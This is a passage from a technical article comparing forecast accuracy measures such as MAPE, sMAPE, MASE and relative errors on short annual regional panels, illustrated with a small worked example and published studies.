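Their tables of results contain many infinite and undefined entries because the Disney and lubricant series both include zeros. Dividing a nonzero error by zero gives an infinite percentage error. If the forecast is also zero, the percentage error is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. The Disney returns are also sometimes negative, which can make the version of sMAPE they used negative.

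Series N0472 causes a different problem, because it has consecutive observations with the same value. The naive forecast is then exactly right, so any relative measure that divides by that forecast's error divides by zero. MAPE is still finite on N0472, since all the M3 data are positive. Hyndman and Koehler concluded that, of all the measures in the tables, only their own MASE was usable for these series.

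The lubricant series is a better parallel for yearly panels than stock returns are, because a small region can easily have a year with no new dwellings or no cases of a disease. One such year makes MAPE infinite for every method that forecast more than zero. Few people would want percentage errors for stock returns, which are already close to percentage changes.

Leaving out the zero years makes the MAPE computable but misleading. Suppose region B had fallen to 0 instead of 8 in year 8. The naive forecast would have missed by 40 instead of 32, but leaving that year out would lower its MAPE over the whole panel from 121% to 65%.

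### Small actual values

MAPE becomes unstable well before a value reaches zero. The next table gives the MAPE of the two forecasts in each region of the example panel.

| Region | Naive | Drift |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5.5% | 0.8% |
| B | 350% | 420% |
| C | 7.9% | 10.8% |
| All three | 121% | 144% |
| A and C only | 6.7% | 5.8% |

The naive forecast wins on the full panel, but region B contributes 96% of its total percentage error and 97% of drift's. Without region B, drift wins. One region also determines the result under pooled MAE, but that region is A, and drift wins.

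A few people more or less in region B can change the whole panel's score. If region B had recorded 16 people instead of 8 in year 8, the naive forecast's MAPE would have been 79% instead of 121%. Adding 8 people to region A's count that year would have changed the MAPE by about 0.1 percentage points.

Davydenko and Fildes found many percentage errors above 100% in monthly sales data for 412 products. They note that such errors often arise merely because actual sales were low, and that the forecasts were not necessarily harmful. They also warn that MAPE can mislead when one method's advantage depends on the level of the series. Small values can therefore distort a comparison even within one unit. Suppose a region records 50 people in one test year and 150 in the next. One method misses by 10 and then by 40, and another by 22 and then by 10. The first has the lower MAPE, 23.3% against 25.3%,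 but the larger average miss, 25 people against 16.

### Forecasts that are too high cost more

A forecast of 100 misses by 50 whether the actual value is 50 or 150, but the percentage error is 100% in the first case and only 33% in the second. If the actual value is fixed at 100 instead, forecasts of 50 and 150 both have an error of 50%.

Forecasters have often confused these two cases. In *Errors on percentage errors*, a post on his blog Hyndsight, Hyndman traces the point to a 1985 book by Armstrong and corrects his own 2006 paper with Koehler. He and Koehler had written that MAPE penalizes positive errors more heavily. The heavier penalty actually falls on negative errors, where the forecast is too high.

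Percentage errors are also limited on only one side. If the actual value is positive, a forecast that is too low but not negative can be off by at most 100%, while one that is too high can be off by any percentage. On the example panel, a useless forecast of zero for every region in both years has a MAPE of exactly 100%, which is lower than that of both the naive forecast and drift.

Tofallis (2015), in *A better measure of relative prediction accuracy for model selection*, warns that choosing between methods by MAPE systematically favours those that predict too low, and that few practitioners know this. The effect is small when the errors are small. With a forecast of 100, actual values of 95 and 105 give errors of 5.3% and 4.8%. This asymmetry will rarely affect the choice of method for a large region one year ahead, but it can for region B.

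### What sMAPE changes

Armstrong proposed an "adjusted MAPE" to remove this asymmetry, and Makridakis later proposed almost the same formula under the name sMAPE. Swapping the forecast and the actual value doesn't change the sMAPE score, so a forecast of 100 for an actual value of 150 scores 40%, as does a forecast of 150 for an actual value of 100.

But sMAPE penalises a forecast that is too low more than one that is too high by the same amount. With an actual value of 100, a forecast of 150 scores 50/125 = 40%, while a forecast of 50 scores 50/75 = 66.7%. Goodwin and Lawton made this objection in *On the asymmetry of the symmetric mean absolute percentage error* (1999). Castle and colleagues give the general formula. If the actual value is μ and the forecast misses by δ, the score is 2δ/(2μ + δ) when the forecast is too high and 2δ/(2μ − δ) when it is too low. The second is always larger,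 so they conclude that sMAPE favours forecasting too high. As with MAPE, the gap is small when the errors are small. Forecasts of 110 and 90 score 9.5% and 10.5%.

Whether this is a fault depends on which errors should count as equal. For positive data, sMAPE depends only on the ratio of the forecast to the actual value, so forecasts of twice the actual value and half of it both score 66.7%. That may suit someone who thinks in growth rates, but it won't suit someone who has to pay for each missing or unused school place. Hyndman similarly argues on Hyndsight that the importance of symmetry depends entirely on the problem.

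Negative values cause a more serious problem. The M3 competition paper defined sMAPE without absolute values in the denominator, and although the M3 data were all positive, some of the forecasts were negative. Drift can easily produce a negative forecast for a declining yearly series. If a region's value falls from 60 to 10 in five years, the average change is −10 a year, so drift forecasts 0 for the next year and −10 for the year after. If the actual value in that second year is 8, the M3 formula gives 18/(−1), or −1,800%, which would cancel out many positive errors in an average.

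The version with absolute values, which M4 used, gives 200% instead. But it gives 200% whenever the forecast and the actual value have opposite signs or exactly one of them is zero, so forecasts of 1 and 1,000 score the same when the actual value is zero. Hyndman could not reproduce the published M3 results with any of the definitions, so a report that uses sMAPE should state the formula it used.

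*Evaluating Accuracy (or Error) Measures*, an INSEAD working paper, found no measure superior to all others but preferred sMAPE and mean squared error for reporting the results of a specific method. Davydenko and Fildes, by contrast, hold that sMAPE solves none of MAPE's problems. That is slightly too harsh, because sMAPE's upper limit of 200% does restrain extreme errors, as Chen, Twycross and Garibaldi (2017) point out in *A new accuracy measure based on bounded relative error*. However, the limit helps little on the example panel. The naive forecast scores 46.6% and drift 48.5%, and region B still accounts for more than 90% of both totals.

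### Quantities without a natural zero

A percentage error makes sense only if zero means "none". Armstrong and Collopy restrict MAPE to data of this kind, which statisticians call ratio-scaled. Temperature in Celsius is the usual example of data that isn't ratio-scaled. A miss of 2°C is 20% of an actual temperature of 10°C, but the same miss is 7% in Fahrenheit.

Regional statistics have less obvious versions of this problem. A miss of one percentage point is 20% of an unemployment rate of 5%, but about 1% of the matching employment rate of 95%. Whether forecasts are scored on unemployment or employment can therefore reverse the ranking of two methods. Suppose one region has an unemployment rate of 4% and another 20%. The first method misses by 2 percentage points in the first region and 1 in the second, while the second method misses by 1 and 4.

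| Quantity scored | MAPE of first method | MAPE of second method |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 27.5% | 22.5% |
| Employment rate | 1.7% | 3.0% |

Percentage errors favour the second method for unemployment but the first for employment, although a forecast of one rate is also a forecast of the other. For either rate, the MAE is 1.5 percentage points for the first method and 2.5 for the second.

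Percentage errors work even less well for net migration, trade balances and growth rates, because these can pass through zero. An average percentage error is not meaningful for a region with net migration of +3 people one year and −400 the next. For all of these quantities, errors in the original units are a better starting point.

### Why a low MAPE can mean little

If a series grows by exactly 3% a year, the naive forecast for the next year misses by 0.03/1.03, or 2.9%. The method has missed all of the growth in a series that anyone could have forecast perfectly, yet its score looks good. Over a six-year test, the length used in M4, the naive forecast's percentage errors rise from 2.9% to 16.3%, and its MAPE is 9.7%.

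That would still pass a widely repeated rule, under which any MAPE below 10% counts as highly accurate. Applied papers usually credit the rule to a 1982 textbook by C. D. Lewis, *Industrial and Business Forecasting Methods*. A fixed threshold does not adjust for how hard the series is to forecast. In region C, the naive forecast has a MAPE of 7.9%, which is highly accurate by this rule. Yet the region had changed by exactly 1 in each training year, and the forecast missed by 3 and then by 5 because it stayed flat while the region's values fell.

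Chen and colleagues describe a similar case, a stock price model whose average error of 1.3% seems excellent but is slightly larger than the price's average daily movement of about 1.2%. In another study, the model had an average error of 84 on a stock index that typically moved by 83. A forecast of no change would have done slightly better in both cases.

A method can also look better because the series is longer. Castle and colleagues derived the approximate expected sMAPE of one-step naive forecasts for several kinds of series. If yearly changes vary around a constant amount, the expected sMAPE falls as the series gets longer. In the simplest case, the series starts at zero and grows by the same amount every year. After T years the sMAPE is 200/(2T + 1) per cent, which is 9.5% after 10 years and 3.3% after 30. The forecast misses by the same number of people in both years, but the level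 of the series is three times as high after 30 years.

Some studies of short yearly series grade their models by other fixed thresholds, which have the same weakness. *Measuring the Level and Potential of China's Food Security Resilience* forecasts a yearly index for 31 provinces from 2010 to 2024 data. It uses a grey model, a method for short series that fits a smooth curve to running totals, and checks the fit with two statistics, the posterior error ratio and the small error probability. *The role of construction of healthcare consortium*, which applies the same kind of model to health workers in China, gives a grading scale for these statistics, in which the top grade, "superior", requires a ratio of at most 0.35 and a probability of at least 0.95.

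The ratio is normally the standard deviation of the errors divided by the standard deviation of the data. A trend makes the standard deviation of the data large, and a forecast that misses by the same amount every year has an error standard deviation of zero. In region A, the naive forecast misses by 40, 40, 30, 50 and 40 in the training years, always in the same direction. Its ratio is below 0.1 and its small error probability is 1, so it would earn the top grade. A comparison with a simple benchmark on the same data would expose the problem.

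### Where MAPE works well

MAPE remains in use despite decades of criticism, partly because people understand it. A planner who hears that forecasts of district populations are typically off by 4% needs no further explanation, but most of the alternatives have to be explained. MAPE also gives each region the same number of terms in the average, which a reader may want if each region has its own council and planners.

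This defence is most convincing for population data. The US Census Bureau paper *Evaluating Forecast Error in State Population Projections Using Census 2000 Counts* reports that MAPE is the measure most often used to evaluate population estimates and projections below the national level. A state's population is never zero or negative and seldom changes by more than a few per cent a year, so the faults described above hardly arise. Hyndman, one of MAPE's best-known critics, writes on Hyndsight that he would rather use either the original MAPE, where it makes sense, or MASE than use sMAPE.

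In *On the validity of MAPE as a measure of population forecast accuracy*, the demographers Tayman and Swanson (1999) grant that MAPE has many desirable properties but object to the widespread practice of using it alone. Demographers also work with villages and small counties, where a single factory or prison can change the population by a large percentage.

A simple check is to calculate both MAPE and sMAPE. If all values are positive and the two scores are nearly equal for every unit, the errors are small enough that the choice of denominator hardly matters. In regions A and C of the example panel, the naive forecast has a MAPE of 6.7% and an sMAPE of 6.6%. In region B, the scores are 350% and 127%, which is a clear reason not to use either.

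### Repairs and their limits

The median absolute percentage error (MdAPE) is the easiest way to limit the effect of extreme percentages. On the example panel, it is 8.5% for the naive forecast and 10.8% for drift. Region B's errors could be ten times as large without changing either figure. But with six errors, the median is the average of the middle two, and for drift both come from region C, so one small region still decides the result, now C instead of B. Armstrong and Collopy recommended MdAPE for comparisons over many series, and a small panel has only a few.

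The median also hides large errors that matter. Davydenko and Fildes cite several studies in which experts' manual adjustments to forecasts improved the MdAPE but worsened the MAPE. They also reject trimming the largest percentage errors, because the errors are skewed and cutting off one tail biases the average.

Demographers developed a less drastic repair called MAPE-R, or rescaled MAPE. It applies a power transformation to the percentage errors to make their distribution roughly symmetric, averages the transformed errors and converts the average back into a percentage. For a given exponent λ, this amounts to:

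MAPE-R = (average of APE^λ)^(1/λ)

Here APE is the absolute percentage error. With λ = 1 the result is the ordinary MAPE. As λ approaches zero, the result approaches the geometric mean, which gives extreme errors much less influence. The analyst chooses the λ that makes the transformed errors as symmetric as possible. For forecasts of the populations of 2,481 US counties in 2000, λ was 0.27. The MAPE of 6.2% was about 40% above the median error, while the MAPE-R of 4.4% was close to it.

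A small panel has too few errors for this procedure. The recommended test of whether the errors are skewed enough to need transforming requires at least eight observations, and the example panel has six. The ranking also depends on the exponent. With the counties' λ of 0.27, drift wins on the example panel, by 37% to 41%. With λ = 0.5, the naive forecast wins by 63% to 67%. The ranking changes at a λ of about 0.4, and six errors are too few to determine reliably whether the right exponent is above or below that.

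Tofallis replaces the percentage error with the logarithm of the ratio of forecast to actual value, ln(f/y). A forecast of twice the actual value gives +0.69 and a forecast of half gives −0.69, so the two errors count equally. In his simulations of data with multiplicative errors, where the scatter grows with the level of the series, this measure was far better than MAPE at selecting the right model. He also proves that minimising the sum of its squares produces forecasts of the geometric mean. For a lognormal distribution, the geometric mean equals the median, so these forecasts are not as low as those that minimise MAPE, but they still add up to too little in a national total.

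The log ratio is undefined if either the forecast or the actual value is zero or negative. Small units also still have a large influence, because a forecast can easily be off by a factor of four for a region of ten people but almost never for a region of a thousand. The next table compares these measures on the example panel, using the mean absolute log ratio.

| Measure | Naive, all regions | Drift, all regions | Naive, without B | Drift, without B |
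|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPE | 121% | 144% | 6.7% | 5.8% |
| MdAPE | 8.5% | 10.8% | 6.4% | 4.2% |
| sMAPE | 46.6% | 48.5% | 6.6% | 5.5% |
| Geometric mean of percentage errors | 24.0% | 15.0% | 6.3% | 2.9% |
| Average absolute log ratio | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.07 | 0.06 |

With all three regions, only the geometric mean favours drift. This is because cutting an error from 4% to 0.8%, as drift does in region A in year 7, improves a geometric mean as much as cutting one from 400% to 80%. A single perfect forecast would make the geometric mean zero, however bad the other forecasts were. Without region B, all five measures favour drift. For this panel, readers therefore learn more from a second result that leaves out the smallest region than from any of the repairs.

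## Scaling by past changes: how MASE works and how it fails on short annual series

The mean absolute scaled error (MASE) divides forecast errors by the average size of a region's past yearly changes, which avoids the unstable denominators of percentage measures. This divisor is fixed before the test begins and is zero only if the past values never changed. On a short annual series, however, it may be calculated from only five or ten changes. When a forecaster averages MASE over several regions, those few changes determine each region's weight in the average.

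### The formulas

For a unit i with T training years, the scale is the average absolute change from one training year to the next:

- Scale(i) = (1/(T − 1)) × Σ |y(i,t) − y(i,t−1)|, summed over years 2 to T
- MASE(i) = MAE(i) / Scale(i)

The scale is also the MAE of one-year-ahead naive forecasts over the training years. For a panel, MASE is usually the average of the units' MASE values.

The squared version is the root mean squared scaled error, RMSSE, which the M5 competition used for retail sales:

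- RMSSE(i) = RMSE(i) / √[(1/(T − 1)) × Σ (y(i,t) − y(i,t−1))²]

The next table applies MASE to the example panel.

| Region | Absolute yearly changes in training | Scale | Naive MAE | Naive MASE | Drift MAE | Drift MASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40, 40, 30, 50, 40 | 40 | 70 | 1.75 | 10 | 0.25 |
| B | 6, 8, 12, 6, 16 | 9.6 | 31 | 3.23 | 37 | 3.85 |
| C | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 4 | 4.00 | 5.5 | 5.50 |
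| Average | | | 35 | 2.99 | 17.5 | 3.20 |

The naive forecast ranks first on MASE, although its pooled MAE is twice that of drift. RMSSE gives nearly the same averages, 2.97 for the naive forecast and 3.18 for drift.

### The case for MASE

In *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, Hyndman and Koehler proposed that scaled errors become the standard measure. MASE has no units, so a region gets the same score whether its statistical office publishes in thousands or in single people. Zero and negative actual values cause no difficulty, because the outcome appears only in the numerator. A forecaster can therefore use MASE for net migration or a trade balance, where percentage errors make no sense.

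Castle and colleagues point out that MASE, unlike sMAPE, stays the same when a constant is added to a series. This removes the contradiction between unemployment and employment rates. A miss of two percentage points is the same size for either rate, and so is every past change, so both rates have the same MASE. MASE also treats forecasts that are too high and too low alike.

MASE is now common in large comparisons of forecasting models. *fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) uses it to score point forecasts on 100 tasks, partly because it balances the contributions of large and small series and handles trends well. The econometrician Philip Hans Franses has defended it because it suits a standard test of equal accuracy.

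On the example panel, MASE spreads influence more evenly across the regions than the other measures. Region A dominates the pooled MAE and region B dominates the MAPE, whereas region A contributes 19% of the naive forecast's total MASE, region B 36% and region C 45%.

### The scale as a weight

For one series and one forecast origin, MASE ranks methods as MAE does, because it divides every method's MAE by the same number. RMSSE likewise ranks them as RMSE does. For a forecaster with a single region, scaling only removes the units.

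With several regions, the average can be written as a weighted sum:

Panel MASE = (1/N) × Σ MAE(i) × (1/Scale(i))

MASE weights each region's error by 1/Scale(i). In the example panel the weights are 1/40, 1/9.6 and 1, so an error of one person in region C counts as much as an error of 40 people in region A. Region C gets this weight because it grew by exactly one person a year, which is unrelated to its importance to anyone using the forecasts.

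The weighting is defensible only if past changes are a good guide to how hard the test years were to forecast. In that case, a miss of four people is more surprising in a region that has always changed by one than in a region that changes by 40. Region C's five identical changes were a poor guide, since the region then fell by three and by two.

One extra observation can reverse the result. Suppose the statistical office finds an earlier figure for region C, 63 in the year before year 1. The series then begins 63, 50, 51, so the first change is a fall of 13 and region C's scale becomes (13 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1)/6 = 3. All the forecasts stay the same, so only the scale changes.

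| Region C's training data | Scale of C | Naive MASE of C | Drift MASE of C | Naive, panel | Drift, panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years 1 to 6 | 1 | 4.00 | 5.50 | 2.99 | 3.20 |
| One earlier year added | 3 | 1.33 | 1.83 | 2.10 | 1.98 |

Drift now wins, even though the forecasts and outcomes are unchanged and the new figure is for a year long before the test. With the original data, drift's gain of 1.5 in region A cancels its loss of 1.5 in region C, so the naive forecast wins because of its result in region B. Tripling the scale of region C cuts drift's loss there to 0.5. Any scale above about 1.7 would have reversed the ranking, so an earlier value six people away from 50 would have been enough.

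RMSSE is more sensitive to such a jump because it squares the changes. The extra year raises region C's RMSSE scale from 1 to 5.4, and the panel averages become 1.85 for the naive forecast and 1.63 for drift.

The weighting problem can also occur within a single series if the scale is recalculated each time the forecast origin moves forward. In region B, the scale is 8 at an origin of year 5, 9.6 at year 6 and 13 at year 7, so an error of 10 people scores 1.25, 1.04 and 0.77 respectively. If one method does better from the early origins and another from the later ones, MASE and MAE can rank them differently. Using the scale from the first origin throughout avoids this.

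### Noise from having few changes

How far a scale can stray by chance is easy to work out in a simple case. Write K for the number of yearly changes in the scale, which is T − 1. Suppose the changes are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The absolute size of one change then has a mean of σ√(2/π), or 0.80σ. Its average square is σ², so its variance is σ²(1 − 2/π) and its standard deviation is 0.60σ. The ratio of standard deviation to mean, called the coefficient of variation, is therefore 0.60/0.80, or about 0.76, for one change. Averaging K independent changes divides this by the square root of K:

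Coefficient of variation of the scale = √(π/2 − 1) / √K ≈ 0.76/√K

This gives 0.34 for five changes, 0.25 for nine and 0.14 for 30. With six training years, and so five changes, the standard deviation of the estimated scale is about a third of the scale's true value. In about four out of ten pairs of equally volatile regions with five changes each, chance alone would give one region at least one and a half times the weight of the other.

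The noise also pushes MASE upwards on average, because a scale that is too small raises the score by more than an equally large error in the other direction lowers it. If the scale is 34% too low, the score is 1/0.66 = 1.52 times what it should be. If the scale is 34% too high, the factor is 1/1.34 = 0.75. The average of the two factors is 1.13. More generally, expanding 1/Scale around the true value gives an average factor of about 1 plus the squared coefficient of variation:

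Average inflation ≈ 1 + 0.57/K

The inflation is about 6% for nine changes and 2% for 30. For five changes the formula gives 11%, but the terms it leaves out raise this to about 14%. Castle and colleagues got a result consistent with this calculation when they simulated 15-year series with independent normal changes around zero. The naive forecast's one-year MASE averaged 1.04, while the true ratio is 1.

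Within a region, the inflation is the same for every method. If all regions have equally long records, it raises the panel averages without favouring any method. If one region has five changes and another has 30, the region with the shorter record gets about 12% more weight on average. This effect is small compared with the chance variation in the weights.

In real series, the scale can be more or less reliable than in this simple case. A steady trend makes it more reliable because the changes are more alike, as in region A, where all five changes lie between 30 and 50. Shocks make it less reliable because a short history usually contains none but occasionally contains one that dominates the scale. Correlation between neighbouring changes also makes it less reliable. For example, Ebrahim and El-Kotory (2026), in *Foundation or Formula?*, simulated seasonal series in which a scale based on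 12 changes varied by a third.

### Growth and the length of the record

Suppose a series grows at a steady rate g and ends the training period at a value Y after K changes. It must have started at Y/(1 + g)^K, so the changes add up to Y − Y/(1 + g)^K, and the scale is this sum divided by K. The naive forecast for the next year misses by gY. Dividing the miss by the scale gives

Naive one-year MASE = K × g / (1 − (1 + g)^−K)

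The value Y cancels, but K does not. The next table shows the result for three growth rates.

| Growth per year | Percentage error | MASE with 5 changes | MASE with 10 changes | MASE with 30 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.0% | 1.06 | 1.11 | 1.34 |
| 5% | 4.8% | 1.15 | 1.30 | 1.95 |
| 10% | 9.1% | 1.32 | 1.63 | 3.18 |

At 5% growth, the forecast misses by 4.8% of the actual value however long the record is, but its MASE is 1.30 with ten past changes and 1.95 with 30. Older changes are smaller in absolute terms because the series was smaller then, so including them lowers the scale and raises MASE. If two regions have the same recent history and the same forecasts, but one has 30 past changes on record and the other has ten, the first region's error counts one and a half times as much in the panel average.

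Decline has the opposite effect. For a region that shrinks by 5% a year, the naive one-year MASE is 0.75 with ten changes and 0.41 with 30, although the percentage error is 5.3% in both cases. With 30 changes per region, the naive forecast's MASE would be nearly five times as high in a region growing by 5% a year as in one shrinking by 5%. This gives an advantage to methods that suit growing regions, which may well include drift.

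Hewamalage and colleagues, by contrast, hold that trends are not a problem for MASE, because the naive errors in the scale already contain the trend. This is correct for a series that grows by a constant amount. If a region adds 40 people every year, the scale is 40 for any length of record, and the naive one-year MASE is always 1. The argument is not correct for a series that grows by a constant percentage.

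Castle and colleagues derived the same distinction for series with random variation. The expected one-year MASE of the naive forecast is approximately 1 if the values vary around a fixed level or the yearly changes vary around a fixed amount. If growth rates vary around a fixed percentage, the expected value follows the formula above, with the average growth factor in place of 1 + g. After comparing these results with the naive forecast's scores on the yearly M3 and M4 data, they concluded that stable growth rates are the most representative case. Percentage growth is therefore probably usual for yearly economic data, though a forecaster should check this for each panel.

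### What simulated histories of different lengths show

The same researchers also scored several methods on forecasts up to six years ahead, using 10,000 simulated series that resemble yearly M4 data. One was the Theta method, which combines exponential smoothing with half the slope of a fitted straight line and did best in the M3 competition. They varied the length of the history, and in one version they gave the methods only the last 40 years of a much longer record.

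| History available | Years used for forecasting | Theta's sMAPE | Theta's MASE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 years | 28 | 16.56 | 4.00 |
| 250 years | 40 | 17.12 | 23.26 |
| 250 years | 250 | 28.20 | 25.68 |

The sMAPE hardly differs between the first two rows, so the forecasts were about equally good relative to the level of the series. MASE is almost six times as high in the second row because its scale included more than two centuries of small early changes that the forecasts did not use.

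A small panel would not show an effect of this size, because nobody has 250 years of regional enrolment data. The ranking of the methods stayed the same, since every simulated series in a given row had the same length, but the gap between them widened. Theta's MASE was 24% higher than that of Cardt, the researchers' own combined method, with 28 years of history, and 40% higher with 250 years of history, of which 40 were used. The corresponding gaps in sMAPE were 19% and 22%. The MASE gap probably widened because the simulated growth rates differed between series. With a long record, the fastest-growing series have the smallest scales relative to their current level, so they dominate the average, and a method that halves the trend does badly on them.

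### A real series: tourism Y5

The yearly tourism series Y5, whose sudden drop in 2003 illustrated the effect of the forecast origin, also shows how much the choice of history can matter. The series, included in the R package Tcomp, rises from 27,186 in 1973 to a peak of 275,892 in 1996, then falls to 116,966 in 2003, the last training year. The four test values are 169,661, 204,625, 213,837 and 234,763.

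The naive forecast is 116,966 for all four years, so its MAE is 88,756. The 30 yearly changes in the training data average 15,792, which gives a MASE of 5.62. But the first 15 changes average about 7,100 and the last 15 about 24,500. Scaling by only the last nine changes gives a MASE of 3.26.

| Changes in the scale | Scale | Naive MASE |
|---|---|---|
| Last 5 | 19,998 | 4.44 |
| Last 9 | 27,186 | 3.26 |
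| Last 15 | 24,512 | 3.62 |
| Last 20 | 21,424 | 4.14 |
| All 30 | 15,792 | 5.62 |

Every row uses the same forecast and outcomes. Growth explains why the score rises as the record lengthens beyond nine changes, but the score with five changes is high because that window leaves out the falls of 40,886 and 64,290 that followed the peak and includes two years in which the figure hardly moved.

None of this affects a comparison within the series. The drift forecast's MAE of 81,274 is 8% lower than the naive forecast's, whatever scale is used. But if Y5 were one region in a panel, the choice between nine and 30 changes would alter its weight by a factor of 1.7.

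### Why a MASE above 1 does not mean worse than naive

MASE scales a method's forecast errors by the errors of one-year-ahead naive forecasts in the training years. A value below 1 therefore does not show that the method beat the naive forecast in the test years, though readers often take it that way. In their study of the M3 data, Hyndman and Koehler correctly explain a value of 2 as forecast errors about twice as large as the one-year naive errors in the training data.

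The difference matters most for forecasts several years ahead. For a random walk, the expected absolute error of the naive forecast grows with the square root of the horizon, so it doubles after four years. For a series that grows by a fixed amount each year, it grows in proportion to the horizon and quadruples. The scale stays at one year throughout. In the simulations by Castle and colleagues, the naive forecast itself had the following MASE:

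| Horizon | Naive forecast | Best method in the test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.63 | 1.37 |
| 2 years | 2.71 | 2.06 |
| 4 years | 4.94 | 3.27 |
| 6 years | 7.51 | 4.67 |

The best method, a hybrid of exponential smoothing and a neural network by Slawek Smyl, also performed best on the yearly M4 data. It beat the naive forecast at every horizon, by 38% at six years, yet its MASE was never below 1. Someone who followed the usual interpretation, that a MASE above 1 means a method is worse than the naive forecast, would have discarded it for its score of 4.67.

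Real data show the same pattern. For the 518 yearly tourism series, the naive forecast's MASE in Tcomp rises from 1.58 one year ahead to 4.40 four years ahead. Its MAPE rises much less, from 21.5% to 28.1%.

MASE scores from studies with different test lengths are not comparable, as Hewamalage and colleagues warn, so a MASE of 1.5 over one year may be no better than a MASE of 3 over six. Later years also dominate an average over horizons. In the simulations, the sixth year contributed 28% of the naive forecast's total over the six-year test, and the first year only 6%. The same would be true of MAE, but the word "scaled" may lead readers to think that MASE already adjusts for the horizon.

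### Flat series and zero scales

If a region's value never changed in the training years, its scale is zero and its MASE is infinite, or undefined for a perfect forecast. This can easily happen with six observations, for example when a small district has the same number of schools every year.

- The function aeon's *mean_absolute_scaled_error*, part of a Python library, returns a large value instead of infinity.
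- Galindo Padilha, de Mattos Neto and Cruz (2026), in *Are We Really Benchmarking Forecasting Models?*, add a small positive constant to the denominator of every series.
- Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *HopFormer*, exclude such series from MASE, which left 189 of 198 series in one set of shop sales and 199 of 200 in another.
- Castle and colleagues set the score to zero.

These conventions can give very different results. Suppose region C had stayed at 55 for all six training years and then recorded 52 and 50 as before. The naive and drift forecasts would both be 55, each with an MAE of 4, and the scale would be zero.

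| Treatment of region C | Naive, panel | Drift, panel |
|---|---|---|
| Add 0.000001 to the scale | about 1,333,335 | about 1,333,335 |
| Exclude the region | 2.49 | 2.05 |
| Set its MASE to zero | 1.66 | 1.37 |

With the added constant, region C dominates the average and the methods appear to tie. A third method that came one person closer in region C would have a far lower average, whatever its errors in the other two regions. Returning a large value has the same effect. Setting the region's score to zero treats every method as perfect there, even one that forecast 5,000 people. Using zero hardly matters for M4's 23,000 yearly series if few of them are flat, but in a panel of three it lowers every average by a third compared with excluding the region.

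Exclusion is the most honest of these conventions, provided that the report names the region and gives its MAE separately. Zhang and colleagues sensibly use only the training data, not the forecasts, to decide whether a series is eligible. They also keep the excluded series in their other measure, MAPE, wherever the actual values allow it.

A nearly flat series is more dangerous than a flat one because the software gives no warning. Suppose an unemployment rate, published to one decimal place, is 5.0, 5.0, 5.1, 5.1, 5.1 and 5.1. The only change is 0.1, so the scale is 0.02, and an error of half a percentage point gives a MASE of 25. Rounding may have produced that change or hidden others. Davydenko and Fildes object to MASE partly because of such small denominators. Shchur and colleagues also warn about scales close to zero, and report checking that none of their benchmark tasks had this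 problem. For a panel of ten regions, listing the scales and looking at the smallest takes a minute.

### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy for the effect of long records is to calculate the scale from the last K changes in every region, where K is the number available in the region with the shortest record. In the example with the additional year for region C, using five changes everywhere removes the fall of 13 and restores the original result. However, this makes the scale noisier in regions with longer records, since a region with 30 changes may now have a scale based on five. A common length also does not correct for differences in growth. With ten changes everywhere, the naive forecast still has a MASE of 1.63 in a region growing by 10% and 1.11 in a region growing by 2%.

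For forecasts more than one year ahead, Hewamalage and colleagues describe scaling by naive errors over the same number of years. A two-year-ahead forecast error is then divided by the average absolute change over two years, so a MASE near 1 again means roughly what it was intended to mean. They add that this is more complicated to implement and harder to interpret. It also leaves fewer changes to average as the horizon grows. Six training years contain five one-year changes, four two-year changes and only one five-year change, and the longer changes overlap.

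Matching the scale to the horizon raises region B's score for year 8 instead of lowering it. The region's two-year changes are 2, 4, 6 and 10 in absolute size, averaging 5.5, while its one-year changes average 9.6. The two-year changes are smaller because the series moved up and down, so successive one-year changes partly cancelled.

Pooling the changes of all regions into a single scale reduces the noise, and division by zero occurs only if every region is flat. In the example panel the pooled scale is (40 + 9.6 + 1)/3 = 16.9. But this gives the same ranking as WAPE and the pooled MAE, so region A again determines the result. Hewamalage and colleagues make this point about any scale shared by a whole data set.

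A compromise is to average percentage changes across all regions and multiply that average by each region's last training value to get the region's scale. The average is the same for every region, so it doesn't affect the ranking of models, which depends only on errors as a share of the last training value. This avoids dividing by tiny test values, but it ignores differences in volatility between regions and needs positive data.

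The last remedy is a floor, a minimum value that replaces any smaller scale. It prevents extreme scores, but someone has to choose it. Hewamalage and colleagues object to similar limits in percentage measures because the right threshold depends on the size of the series and the result no longer estimates a clear quantity. In the example panel, the naive forecast ranks first with a floor of 1.5 people, but drift ranks first with a floor of 2 people.

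| Scale used on the example panel | Naive MASE | Drift MASE |
|---|---|---|
| All five changes of each region | 2.99 | 3.20 |
| Last three changes of each region | 2.83 | 3.00 |
| Matched to the horizon | 2.80 | 3.11 |
| Pooled over the regions | 2.08 | 1.04 |
| Each region's own, with a floor of 1.5 | 2.55 | 2.59 |
| Each region's own, with a floor of 2 | 2.33 | 2.28 |

Because MASE has so many possible versions, a report has to state which past changes went into the scale. When the naive forecasts from the tourism competition were recalculated for Tcomp, the MAPEs matched the published ones exactly, but the MASEs were slightly higher. The data were the same, so the two calculations presumably defined MASE in slightly different ways.

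None of these remedies helps if the test years differ in kind from the training years. Hewamalage and colleagues illustrate this with a series that shifts abruptly at the forecast origin. The method they test has smaller errors than the benchmark in the test period, yet its MASE is above 1, which suggests that it did worse. Region C is a mild case of the same problem. Its scale of 1 comes from six calm years, and no change to the length or horizon of the scale could have accounted for the decline that followed.

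## Comparing each unit with a benchmark forecast: relative errors and how to average them

The scale in MASE comes from the training years, so it could not reflect region C's later decline. Relative errors avoid this problem by dividing a method's error by that of a benchmark forecast, often the naive forecast, over the same test years. A year that is hard to forecast then tends to raise both errors. A ratio below 1 means the method was more accurate than the benchmark.

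Forecasters calculate this ratio at three different stages, and the results are easy to confuse.

- Some divide each error by the benchmark's error for the same unit and year. The arithmetic mean of these ratios is the mean relative absolute error (MRAE), the geometric mean is the GMRAE and the median is the MdRAE.
- Others divide a unit's MAE by the benchmark's MAE for that unit, which gives one relative MAE per unit. The geometric mean of the relative MAEs is the AvgRelMAE.
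- Others average over the whole panel first and then divide the method's average by the benchmark's. M4 ranked its entries in this way, using the overall weighted average (OWA), which is the mean of two ratios: the method's sMAPE over the benchmark's, and the method's MASE over the benchmark's.

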